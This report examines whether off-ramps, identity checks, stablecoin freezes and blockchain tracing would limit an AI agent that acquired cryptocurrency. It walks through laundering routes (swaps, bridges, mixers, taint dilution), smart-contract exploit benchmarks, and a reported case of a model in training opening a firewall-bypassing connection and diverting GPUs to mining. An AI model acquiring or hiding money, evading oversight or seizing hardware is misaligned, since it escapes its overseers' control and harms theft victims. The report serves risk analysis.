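# Off-ramps, identity checks and asset freezes as limits on AI-acquired money

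## How money moves between blockchains, exchanges and banks

Off-ramps, identity checks and asset freezes are the main obstacles to turning cryptocurrency of doubtful origin into money its holder can spend in the ordinary economy. An off-ramp is any service that turns cryptocurrency into bank money or cash. Licensed off-ramps must verify their customers' identities, and the companies that issue some digital tokens can freeze them before the holder reaches an off-ramp. Legislators and companies designed these controls with human customers and thieves in mind. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending payments, without a person approving each one. It would face the same controls if it earned cryptocurrency by trading or took it by exploiting a flaw in someone's software.

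Each control acts at a particular point on the money's route, so this section follows one payment from start to finish, leaving out fees. The owner starts with 100,000 dollars in USDT, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. They swap it for ether, the coin of the Ethereum blockchain, move the ether to a second blockchain, sell it for dollars at an exchange and withdraw them to a bank account. The steps are the same whether the owner is a thief or an importer paying a supplier.

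### Addresses, keys and issuers

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions. Many computers keep identical copies of it, and no bank controls a master version. The ledger lists balances by address, a string of letters and digits that works like an account number. Wallet software derives the address from a secret key, which is a very large random number. The address can be public because nobody can work out the key from it. To make a payment, the holder's software uses the key to sign an instruction to send an amount to another address. The computers that keep the ledger can check the signature without seeing the key, and they add the payment if the signature is valid and the balance is large enough.

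*Crypto Money Laundering* (Jiang, 2026) explains that users can create as many blockchain addresses as they like without giving any personal information, but every transaction is public. Blockchains are therefore pseudonymous, which is weaker than anonymous, because investigators can trace funds from address to address, and a single link between an address and a person can expose a long history of payments.

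Bitcoin and ether have no issuer. The network creates new coins under its own rules to reward the computers that add transactions to the ledger. A coin is not a claim on any company, so no company can disable it. One operator can leave a payment out of the batch of transactions it is assembling, but the sender can wait for another operator to include it. Blocking an address permanently would take the agreement of most of the network. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a basic property of Bitcoin that people can join and leave without the risk of a controlling party freezing their assets.

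USDT, issued by Tether, and its main rival, USDC, issued by Circle, are stablecoins. The issuer takes in dollars, holds reserves against them and creates tokens of the same value. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, records how many tokens each address holds. The issuer usually deploys this program and keeps special powers in it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering, reports in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) that issuers can bar particular addresses from transacting in their token and can take tokens out of circulation. Qin and colleagues found in 2021 that Tether had already destroyed nearly 44 million USDT at addresses it had blacklisted. A few stablecoins have no freeze function, and FATF names DAI as one of them.

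The example uses a stablecoin because much of the relevant money is held in stablecoins. FATF puts the value of all stablecoins at 316 billion dollars in October 2025, about 8% of the value of all cryptocurrency. It also cites an estimate by the analytics company Chainalysis that stablecoins made up 84% of illicit transaction volume in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Transactions Rose to Record $33 Trillion in 2025* (2026) reports total stablecoin transactions of 33 trillion dollars that year, including 18.3 trillion in USDC and 13.3 trillion in USDT. That total is a poor measure of how many people buy things with stablecoins, since trading in other cryptocurrencies may drive much of the demand.

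### From the wallet to a second blockchain

The 100,000 USDT starts in a self-custody wallet, which regulators call an unhosted wallet. This is a blockchain address controlled by whoever holds its secret key, with no company in between. Tether can see the balance and every transfer in or out, because the ledger is public, and it can freeze the tokens, but it generally cannot see who owns them. FATF distinguishes a primary market, where customers buy tokens from the issuer or redeem them with it and go through identity checks, from a secondary market, where everyone else trades the tokens among themselves. Most holders are in the secondary market. Tether can therefore stop a payment by someone it cannot identify, provided that somebody tells it which address to block.

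If the holder sent the USDT to another self-custody wallet, no company would act as an intermediary, so none would have a duty to report the transfer. Nobody has a firm figure for how much money moves this way. FATF tried to measure it in earlier work, but the data companies' figures differed too widely for it to give a definitive number.

The owner next swaps the USDT for ether on a decentralised exchange, a program on a blockchain that trades one token for another without an operator holding the coins. In the usual design, other users have deposited both tokens in a common pool, and the program takes in USDT and pays out ether at a price that depends on what the pool contains. Both halves of the trade happen in a single transaction, or neither does. Anyone can see the trade, but it doesn't reveal the owner's name.

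Whether anyone can stop a transaction depends on the program that handles it. Qin and colleagues test how centralised a financial service is by asking whether users keep hold of their assets, whether anyone can single-handedly censor a transaction, and whether anyone can single-handedly stop the whole system. They count a service as purely decentralised only if users keep their assets and nobody has either of those powers. Plenty of services that call themselves decentralised would fail this test. Jiang treats decentralisation as a spectrum that runs through a project's development, governance and daily operation, and thinks that arguably only Bitcoin sits near the fully decentralised end. FATF writes that many such arrangements are "decentralised in name only", which matters because regulators can hold a person with real control over a program responsible.

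Tether could stop this payment only while the owner held USDT. After the swap, the owner has ether, which no issuer can freeze. The USDT is now in the pool and belongs to the people who funded it, so freezing the pool's address would lock up their money and not the owner's.

A bridge is a service that moves value from one blockchain to another. Blockchains cannot read or write one another's ledgers, so a bridge typically locks the coin on the first chain and creates a "wrapped" token on the second to represent it. A company may run the bridge, a group of operators may approve transfers jointly, or the process may be largely automated. The operators can see both ends of a transfer but, as Jiang notes, users do not go through the identity checks that a centralised exchange would require. Only the person or group that controls the bridge, if there is one, can refuse a transfer or pause the service.

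Bridges can also weaken freezes on stablecoins. When someone moves USDT to another chain as a wrapped token, the original stays locked on the first chain under Tether's control, but another party's program controls the wrapped version. FATF warns that this may reduce an issuer's ability to freeze funds. The problem does not arise when the issuer issues its own token directly on the second chain.

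A thief might well add a mixer to this route. A mixer is a service or joint transaction that pools many users' coins so that payments in and out are hard to match. Some mixers have an operator, who takes custody of the coins and could steal them or shut down. Others are programs that hold the pool themselves. Both kinds conceal more when more people use them, because an observer has more deposits to match against each withdrawal. Investigators call this middle stage of money laundering "layering" and a quick series of moves across coins and blockchains "chain hopping".

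### The exchange and the bank

The centralised exchange, a company that holds and trades customers' coins, is the first party the owner meets that must ask for a name. It gives the customer a deposit address and keeps the address's secret key. Once the coins arrive, the customer has a claim on the exchange, much as a depositor has a claim on a bank. Nobody can refuse an incoming payment on a blockchain, so the exchange cannot stop the coins from arriving, but it can decline to credit them to the customer, and it can block their sale or withdrawal.

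An exchange that follows the rules knows more than anyone earlier on the route. It has the customer's identity document and usually proof of address, and it can trace the deposit back through the public ledger. The customer's sale of ether for dollars normally appears only in the exchange's internal books, so an outside investigator can trace the coins to the exchange but must ask the company what happened after that.

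Even so, exchanges can't always tell whose money they are handling. Jiang describes nested services, in which a small exchange keeps an account at a large one and trades there for its own customers. The large exchange sees one business client with heavy traffic and may know nothing about the people behind it. Over-the-counter brokers, who arrange large private trades, often route their orders through large exchanges in a similar way. Unlicensed brokers are also off-ramps themselves, and according to FATF they typically want payment in stablecoins.

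The owner could in principle ask Tether to redeem the USDT for dollars, but issuers typically redeem tokens only for their primary customers, so most holders have to sell to somebody else. As a result, much illicit money passes through a few companies. Jiang cites Chainalysis figures showing that five services received 71.7% of all the illicit funds sent to off-ramps in 2023. The figure is now three years old and covers only funds that Chainalysis had identified as illicit.

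In the last step, the exchange's bank sends roughly 100,000 dollars to the owner's bank, which sees the customer's name, the amount and that the money came from a cryptocurrency exchange. The transfer carries no record of the swap or the bridge, so the bank must rely on the exchange's checks or ask the customer where the money came from. It can hold the payment, return it or close the account. Qin and colleagues observed in 2021 that some institutions investigated funds from decentralised services at length, while others refused them because the checks cost too much.

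### Who has to check, and for what

Anti-money-laundering law works mainly by placing duties on intermediaries. They must verify each customer's identity through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which for an individual covers legal name, date of birth, address and an identity document. They must monitor customers' transactions for unusual patterns and report any they find to the authorities, though a report does not by itself stop the payment. They must also screen for sanctions by comparing customers and transactions with government lists of people and organisations with whom business is forbidden, and a match does stop the payment.

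Jiang describes how United States law added these duties in stages. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required financial institutions to keep records and report to the government, for instance on cash transactions above $10,000. The Patriot Act of 2001 added formal compliance programmes and stricter identity checks. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 extended the definitions to "value that substitutes for currency", which includes cryptocurrency.

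FATF's standards place similar duties on exchanges, brokers and companies that hold coins for others, but each country has to write the standards into its own law, and some have not. When an exchange sends a customer's coins to a self-custody wallet, FATF expects the exchange to collect information on both sender and recipient. The duties do not cover companies that only make wallet hardware or software. They also largely exclude individuals who pay one another directly, although sanctions can still bind those individuals. The duties apply to a decentralised exchange or bridge if somebody has control or sufficient influence over it. If nobody does, there may be no one for them to apply to.

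The anti-money-laundering duties of stablecoin issuers are still unsettled. The FATF standards don't cover a company merely for issuing a token, but they do cover one that exchanges the token for customers' money as a business. Japan places duties on both issuers and intermediaries. The United States is still writing its rules. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, directs regulators to treat licensed issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, issued a final rule on 21 October 2026 that covers reserves and redemption and takes effect on 18 January 2027. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* notes that this rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking.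 Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) lists the rules on those subjects and on customer identification as still proposed.

The proposed identity rule would leave most holders unidentified. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the rule covers only customers who deal directly with the issuer, and that the agencies provisionally rejected a duty to check every holder as unfeasible. Under the rule, Tether or any other issuer could still freeze the 100,000 USDT in the owner's wallet but would have no duty to know who the owner was.

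| Step | Who can stop the payment | Control that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| USDT in a self-custody wallet | Tether | Issuer freeze |
| Swap on a decentralised exchange | Nobody, unless someone has kept control of the program | Tracing |
| Bridge to a second blockchain | The bridge's operators, if it has any | Tracing; refusal or pause by the operators |
| Sale at a centralised exchange | The exchange | Identity check, monitoring, sanctions screening, account block |
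| Withdrawal to a bank account | The exchange and the banks | Identity check, monitoring, sanctions screening, hold or return of the payment |

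## What has to be judged about an AI agent's money

If an AI agent owned the 100,000 USDT in the example, the wallet, the swap and the bridge would work exactly as before, because software can sign a payment as well as a person can. The agent would run into trouble at the exchange's identity check, because it has no identity document of its own. That difference suggests an argument that money would do an AI agent little good:

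1. An AI agent can obtain money, by trading or by taking it.
2. Money adds to the agent's power only when it buys usable resources, meaning computing power, software services, human labour or goods.
3. To buy them, the agent has to get its money past a control, such as an identity check, an issuer freeze or a sanctions screen.
4. These controls usually hold.
5. Money is therefore a weak route to power for an AI agent.

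Premise 1 is a concession, because the conclusion is easier to reach if agents turn out to be bad at getting money. The size of the sums still matters, because "usually" in premise 4 means that some money gets through. If the controls stop 95% of what an agent takes, it keeps $5,000 out of $100,000, or $500,000 out of $10 million. Whether that is a weak route to power depends on what the resources cost and how many times the agent can try. Tests of agents on vulnerable software give some idea of the amounts.

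Coins in a wallet don't provide computing power or labour, so premise 2 is nearly true by definition, except that money can serve as working capital for getting more money. Premise 3 is much more open to dispute. It is false wherever a seller takes cryptocurrency directly without asking who is paying, so judging it requires evidence of what sellers of computing power and labour actually accept.

Premise 4 has the longest record behind it. Investigators have traced stolen funds, issuers have frozen them, courts have ordered seizures, and some human thieves have kept the money anyway. Researchers have also tested agents on identity checks. The human record is an imperfect guide to how agents would fare. Police can arrest a human thief, which probably makes human thieves more cautious than an agent would need to be. An agent also cannot show its own face to a camera, which makes identity checks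 harder for it.

### The positions and who holds them

Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, come closest to directly rejecting the argument. They claim that cryptocurrency, unlike bank money, gives an agent what they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

Autonomy means that nobody can hold up the agent's payments as a bank could. Marino and Juels worry about innocent activity as well as crime. An agent could make ordinary trades that nobody would have reason to object to, then spend the profit on computing power for a cyberattack. Payments are also irreversible, so no institution can undo a theft or a mistaken transfer.

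Anonymity here means that observers may be unable to link an address to a particular agent, or even to tell that software controls it. An agent that had escaped its developers' control could trade for a long time without standing out from other traders.

Automaticity affects whether others will deal with an agent. A smart contract can hold the buyer's money and release it once the seller has met the conditions, so the seller doesn't need to trust the buyer. An agent with no name, reputation or standing in court could therefore still find suppliers. Some would be criminals, but a business that rents out computing power in good faith might also unknowingly sell to an agent.

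The claim about autonomy is too strong as stated. Marino and Juels write that nobody can ever freeze an account on a blockchain, but they also acknowledge that stablecoin issuers can freeze and confiscate funds, and they suggest that issuers could require proof of human approval for payments that look anomalous. They accept that exchanges and other off-ramps are points of control, but argue that users can get around them, for instance through exchanges that enforce identity checks poorly. Premise 4 is a claim about frequency, and the existence of such exchanges does not show how often money gets through them or what it costs.

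A deeper disagreement is about how much having money differs from having resources. Marino and Juels call acquiring cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources, since it is so easy to swap for goods and services. If they are right, controls have little opportunity to intervene between the two. They cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and includes setting up a Bitcoin wallet in its tests of whether a model could replicate itself. But passing that task shows only that a model can receive money, which establishes premise 1 at most.

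The most thorough review of the area is *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from IC3, an academic research group on cryptocurrencies. Juels is one of the survey's editors, so it is not independent of the position paper. The survey introduces the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might deploy such an agent on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape and copy itself.

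Allen and colleagues note that FinCEN's 2013 guidance treats exchangers, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters. An agent that uses only self-custody wallets and pays other agents directly never deals with an exchanger, and if no human directs its transactions, it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue.

On the other side, they cite tests by Black and colleagues in which models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers, but not all of them, and had particular trouble with identity verification. They also note that the new payment protocols for agents, such as x402, which lets websites charge software for each request, run overwhelmingly on stablecoins. Circle or Tether can therefore freeze the form of money that is most convenient for an agent.

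Nobody seems to have argued at length that off-ramps and identity checks would stop an AI agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) comes closest, calling banks' demands for passports and other official documents "insurmountable for autonomous agents", but it uses this as a reason to build an economy for agents on blockchains, where they need no documents. In a section on opposing views, Marino and Juels acknowledge that off-ramps can remove both the agent's freedom from control and its anonymity, but they don't develop the point. The five-step argument is therefore a reconstruction, and no author has defended it against objections.

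These positions all concern controls that outsiders operate, but an agent's owner can add others. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends wallets with spending caps, lists of approved recipients and emergency revocation, which should keep working even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. These limits apply only when an agent uses the wallet its owner provided, and some developers build agents that make their own keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run in trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor where an agent can generate a key. Not even the person who deployed the agent can extract that key, so a court would gain little by ordering that person to hand it over.

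### Trading profit, disputed gains and theft

Different controls would apply to an agent's money depending on how the agent got it, mainly because most freezes and seizures start with a complaint.

| Kind of money | Who is likely to complain | Controls likely to act |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful trading profit | Usually nobody | Identity checks, and questions about the source of funds at an exchange or bank |
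| Disputed exploit profit | The users or developers of the program, while the taker claims that the code allowed it | Tracing and identity checks; a freeze or seizure may have to wait until a court or prosecutor takes a side |
| Plain theft | The owner and the police | Tracing, issuer freezes, exchange blocks, identity checks and seizure; sanctions if the authorities link the theft to a listed person or group |

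If the agent's money is lawful trading profit, premise 4 depends almost entirely on identity checks. No victim has reported the address and no investigator has labelled it, so an exchange's software would not flag the deposit. The agent would still need an account, and opening one with a false document would be fraud even though it earned the money lawfully.

There is little evidence that agents can earn much by lawful trading. In the best-known case, an agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a token named $GOAT and promoted it online. According to Marino and Juels, the agent's holding rose to more than $1 million. The gain came more from publicity than from trading skill, and selling the whole holding at once might have brought in much less. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024 on which agents with their own wallets issue tokens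 to pay their running costs and create successor agents. Some survived and others went extinct under market pressure.

A separate study from IC3 is more discouraging about trading. The researchers surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found that most platforms showed no clear evidence of agents executing trades on their own, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading*. The platforms' tokens had a combined valuation above $3 billion. Holders collectively lost $191.7 million, while the top 1% captured 81.4% of the gains. These gains and losses are for people who bought the tokens, so they do not measure how well any agent traded.

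Disputed exploit profit comes from using a program in a way that its code permits but its developers did not intend. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents on smart contracts in a project with Anthropic, found a small example. A service that launches tokens collected trading fees and reserved part of them for each token's creator. If the creator had not named a beneficiary, anyone could name an address and withdraw the fees. Somebody who did so would not have stolen a password or broken into a computer, and could say that they had used a public function as written. An exchange or issuer might prefer to leave the dispute to a court.

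Plain theft, such as taking a secret key from its owner or breaking into a company's systems to send its coins elsewhere, leaves much less room for argument. The victim can usually identify the receiving addresses from the public ledger and ask issuers and exchanges to block them.

This sorting mostly supports the sceptic's view. In published tests, agents have shown the most skill at exploits, which tend to produce a complaint and trigger several controls. Lawful trading would trigger the fewest controls, but agents have shown the least skill at it.

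### Exploits in simulation

Most of the large dollar figures for AI agents come from simulations. Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the agent gets the source code, a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, and 60 minutes to write a script that takes money. It succeeds if its balance of the blockchain's own coin, such as ether, rises by at least 0.1 coins.

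Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts for a simulated $550.1 million. Some of the models might have read about these attacks in training, so Xiao and colleagues separately examined the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, together exploited about 56% of those contracts, for up to $4.6 million.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after 1 January (*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, with eight attempts at each, and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the second-placed model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, simulated revenue has doubled about every 0.7 months.

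These totals depend heavily on a few valuable contracts. Two contracts made up 92% of the value in the earlier test on recent attacks. Xiao and colleagues found that revenue depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and that more complex exploits did not pay better. A rising total can therefore mean that a model has exploited one more large contract, so it is a poor forecast of steady income.

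Success rates on other tests are lower than Mythos Preview's, though the tasks differ. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents EVMbench, a test that uses 117 flaws from 40 audits. In its exploit mode, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on past attacks across nine blockchains and reports a best exploitation score of 43.7%. Its top agent, which used GPT-5.5, took a simulated $57.4 million over 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 in total.

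The low running cost is misleading if taken alone, because somebody has already chosen contracts with a known flaw. A real agent has to find them. EVMbench's developers concluded, as *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) recounts, that discovery is the main bottleneck, ahead of constructing the transactions. Discovery is still far from complete with newer models. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 of EVMbench's 120 annotated flaws, or 51.7%. (OpenAI's own page now counts 117.)

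Xiao and colleagues measured the cost of searching more directly. In October 2025 they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. Running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476, which leaves $218 of profit. Stronger models explain part of the gap between $218 and $35 million, but much of it comes from choosing the targets in advance. Xiao and colleagues expect searching to get cheaper, since an attacker could filter out unpromising contracts and newer models need less computation per exploit. Across four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model processed per successful exploit fell by 70.2%.

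The simulations also make the agent's task easier in other ways. SCONE-bench gives it a million ether or the equivalent coin as working capital, which no real agent could count on. EVMbench runs on a clean private blockchain and leaves out anything that depends on precise timing. OpenAI notes that many widely used contracts get much more scrutiny than the ones in its test and may be harder to exploit.

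SCONE-bench measures nothing after the stolen money reaches the agent's balance, which is its most important omission for the five-step argument. A high score therefore supports premise 1 but is not evidence about premises 3 and 4. The scoring does matter for stablecoin freezes, because the agent's balance must rise in the blockchain's own coin, so a successful script has to sell any other tokens it takes. On Ethereum, the proceeds would already be in ether, which no issuer can freeze, by the time the victim noticed the loss.

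### What has happened outside simulation

Xiao and colleagues never ran an exploit on a live blockchain, but other people removed money from both flawed contracts. The researchers were arranging a rescue for one contract when an anonymous volunteer recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners. An attacker independently found the flaw in the other contract, the one with the unclaimed fees, and took about $1,000 four days after the agent had found it. An agent running exploits on a live blockchain would compete with both rescuers and attackers for the same money.

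The clearest case of an agent starting to make money without instructions involves ROME, a model that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training to carry out software tasks. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the first warning came from security monitoring, not the training results. When the researchers compared the alarms with the model's logs, they found that the agent itself had started the actions that set them off. It had connected an Alibaba cloud server to an outside computer in a way that can let the outside computer past a firewall. It had also diverted graphics processors assigned for its training to cryptocurrency mining, which means doing computations for a blockchain in return for new coins.

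Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that no prompt had asked for mining or for the connection. The researchers responded by tightening restrictions and changing the training process. Axios describes the mining as an attempt and gives no figure for any coins. The account is the researchers' own, and neither they nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios' questions.

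ROME is evidence that training can produce an agent that starts earning money unprompted, but it does not show that an agent could keep or spend the money. Mined coins would also be difficult for the controls to handle, because they come from the blockchain's own reward system and no earlier owner reports them missing. They would look like lawful income on the ledger, even though the agent used computing power without permission to mine them.

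ROME already had computing power and used it to seek money, whereas the five-step argument assumes that an agent needs money to get computing power. An agent that can take over hardware directly does not need to buy it, so identity checks and freezes do not protect the hardware. In ROME's case, security staff protected it by monitoring the company's own network.

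## Tracing stolen funds across blockchains

Freezes and exchange screening both depend on tracing, because Tether must be told which address to freeze and an exchange must recognise stolen coins to refuse them. Companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic sell tracing software and databases of labelled addresses to police forces and to exchanges that screen deposits. Premise 4's claim that the controls "usually hold" therefore depends partly on how good the tracing is.

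### Labelling and grouping addresses

An investigator starts with the victim's address. The ledger shows where the stolen money went, so the investigator can label the receiving addresses as the thief's. Labels for other addresses come from many places. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) uses labels from public reports on Etherscan (a website for looking up Ethereum transactions), from security firms, from the United States sanctions list, and from the blockchain entries that Tether and Circle make when they blacklist an address.

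A thief can create new addresses for free, so investigators next have to work out which addresses one party controls. Bitcoin's design helps because a wallet holds separate amounts, like banknotes in odd denominations, and has to spend each one whole. Suppose a payer holds 2, 3 and 1 coins at three addresses and owes a seller 5.5. Ignoring fees, the wallet spends all three amounts in one transaction, which sends 5.5 coins to the seller and returns 0.5 to the payer as change, often at a new address.

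Investigators group addresses mainly by co-spending, the rule that addresses whose coins fund the same transaction probably share an owner. Schwinger explains in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (2024) that this is because the sender needs the secret key of every contributing address. If an address in the group later receives more coins and spends them alongside a new address, the new address joins the group.

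The rule fails when several people fund a transaction together. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy explains that in a coinjoin, each person contributes coins without sharing keys. Tracing companies have developed, or tried to develop, ways to spot these transactions. If they miss one, the rule can group strangers' addresses together, and the error spreads as the group grows. The rule correctly groups an exchange's addresses, because the exchange holds the keys to its customers' coins, but this reveals nothing about the customers.

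The software uses a second rule to guess which output is the change. In the example, a correct guess adds the payer's new address to the group, while a wrong one adds the seller's. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) points out that researchers lack reliable data on which outputs are change, so studies of new rules often don't measure accuracy. *The Devil Behind the Mirror* (2024), a study of criminal campaigns on the dark web, avoided both rules because they can produce false positives.

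Chainalysis's commercial program, Reactor, also looks for technical patterns distinctive to a particular large service, such as the size of the data in its transactions. The company adds information from outside the blockchain, including leaked data, court documents and lists of addresses that exchanges share.

An ordinary Ethereum payment comes from a single address with a single balance, so co-spending doesn't apply. Investigators have to rely on weaker signs that two addresses share an owner, such as getting their first funds from the same place or paying into the same exchange account.

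### Following swaps and bridges to an exchange

A swap on a decentralised exchange is usually easy to follow, since both halves of the trade sit in one transaction. If a thief swaps stolen USDT for ether, the investigator follows the ether from there. Because a third party's software may submit a transaction for somebody else, Juvinski and colleagues use the stablecoin program's own log of transfers, which records the actual payer and recipient.

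Bridges are harder to trace funds through because the deposit and the payout are on different ledgers. Some bridges publish an identifier that appears on both. Otherwise the investigator looks for a payout of about the right size soon after the deposit, and on a busy bridge several may match. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) notes that exchange services that never take custody of users' coins have recently multiplied, which leaves investigators with fewer companies to ask for records.

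The investigator hopes to trace the funds to an address belonging to a centralised exchange. In one case from *StableAML*, about 90 USDT left the mixer Tornado Cash at 04:44. Most of it passed through two wallets and reached Binance, a large exchange, at 05:10. Anyone could follow these transfers on the ledger, but only Binance could know whose account received the money.

This stage depends on having a label for the destination. BlockSec's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company, which sells tracing tools, can't always classify money sent to unlabelled parties. BlockSec also classifies each service by its main line of business, so a firm that runs both an exchange and another business may end up in the wrong category.

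### When stolen and clean coins mix

Suppose an Ethereum address receives 10 stolen ether and 30 clean ether. It then sends 10 to Alice's account at an exchange and, a little later, 10 to Ben's. Ether in a single balance is interchangeable, so there is no fact about which coins went to Alice. The exchange still has to decide whether to block her, so it needs a convention for assigning "taint", the share of a payment that it treats as stolen.

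Three conventions are common for deciding how much of a payment is tainted when an address holds both stolen and other coins. Under the poison rule, any payment from an address that has received stolen coins is wholly tainted. Under the haircut rule, each payment is tainted in the same proportion as the balance it came from, so if 10 of the 40 coins at an address were stolen, every payment from it is 25% tainted. Under first in, first out, coins are treated as leaving in the order they arrived, so a payment's taint depends on when the stolen coins arrived relative to the others.

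| Rule | Tainted ether sent to Alice (of 10) | Tainted ether sent to Ben (of 10) | Tainted ether left behind (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Haircut | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| First in, first out, stolen coins arrived first | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First in, first out, stolen coins arrived last | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under the poison rule, an exchange blocks both Alice and Ben. Under the haircut rule, an exchange that blocks deposits with more than 20% taint stops both, while one with a 30% limit lets both through. Under first in, first out, an exchange blocks only Alice if the stolen coins arrived first, and nobody if they arrived last. Even if two exchanges agree on every fact of the trace, one could therefore block a customer whom the other accepts.

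Each rule also creates its own problems as the money moves on. Under the poison rule, 10 stolen ether have become 40 tainted ether, and the total grows whenever tainted coins mix with clean ones. Applying the rule to a decentralised exchange's pool would taint everyone who traded there afterwards. A malicious sender could also taint a stranger's address with a tiny payment of tainted coins, since nobody can refuse incoming coins.

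The haircut rule keeps the total at 10 but spreads it thinly. If Alice's coins were mixed again with three times as many clean ones, the taint would fall from 25% to 6.25%, and another such round would reduce it to about 1.6%. Few exchanges could block coins at that level without also blocking many honest customers. First in, first out also keeps the total at 10 and avoids the dilution, but it is arbitrary, since Ben escapes a block only because Alice's payment went first.

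On Bitcoin, the owner can spend a stolen amount separately from clean ones, so the problem arises only once a transaction combines them.

### Detection by machine learning

All of this assumes that somebody has reported a theft, but detection models can look for laundering where nobody has. Greenberg reports in *A vast new data set could supercharge the AI hunt for crypto money laundering* that researchers from Elliptic, MIT and IBM trained one on Bitcoin data. They collected chains of transactions that led from known criminals to exchanges, and trained the model to recognise other chains of a similar shape rather than to label individual wallets as criminal. They also published the training data, about 200 million transactions that Elliptic had tagged and classified, which they described as a thousand times larger than any earlier public set of its kind.

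Juvinski and colleagues collected every transfer of the stablecoins USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025, about 335 million transfers among 55 million addresses. Their sources had flagged 363,887 of these addresses as malicious or suspicious. The researchers sampled 16,433 flagged and unflagged addresses, of which 48.7% were normal, 36.5% were linked to cybercrime and 14.8% were under sanctions or an issuer freeze. For each address, they calculated 68 features, such as bursts of transfers, repeated payments of the same amount and indirect links to flagged addresses.

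Juvinski and colleagues found that models combining many decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no tests) did better than neural networks that take the network of transfers as input. They compared the models by macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and weights the three classes equally.

The study's design probably makes detection look easier than it would be at an exchange. The researchers excluded any normal address within two or three transfers of a known illicit one, which removed many of the hard cases. Some of the model's features measure closeness to flagged addresses, and the researchers acknowledge that these flags come from the same pool of sources as the answers the model has to predict. The features also cover each address's whole history, including transfers an exchange would not yet have seen when the deposit arrived. The researchers present the model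 as a way to decide which addresses a compliance officer should examine first.

The share of illicit addresses in the sample matters even more. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of illicit addresses and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. In a sample like *StableAML*'s, where about half the addresses are illicit, roughly 95% of its flags would be correct. Among all 55 million addresses, only 0.66% are labelled illicit, so the same detector would flag about 346,000 addresses correctly and 2.7 million wrongly. Only about one flag in nine would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.6% of normal addresses.

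Existing systems are not obviously better. Juvinski and colleagues cite research that reports a false positive rate above 95% for conventional rule-based monitoring, which presumably means that more than 95% of alerts are wrong. An honest trading agent might trigger more than its share of these alerts, since rapid bursts and repeated identical payments are normal for software.

### How accurate tracing is

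The best independent test of a tracing company's labels compares them with records that police seized. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) proposed using seized wallets for this, because they show which addresses a party actually controlled. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested Chainalysis's labels against records from three seized services, the mixer BestMixer and the dark-web markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market.

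Chainalysis produced few false positives (less than 0.5%). Its accuracy otherwise ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, which Lubbertsen and colleagues describe as a reliable lower bound. When Chainalysis linked an address to one of these services, it was nearly always right, but it could miss a large part of the service's activity. Coverage changed over time and depended heavily on whether the company had identified certain key addresses. The researchers found the results hard to generalise when they added a second tracing company.

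These services were large, with many addresses and customers. A lone thief, whether human or AI, leaves fewer transactions to analyze, but the victim can identify the address where tracing starts. The figures may therefore be too high or too low for a lone thief.

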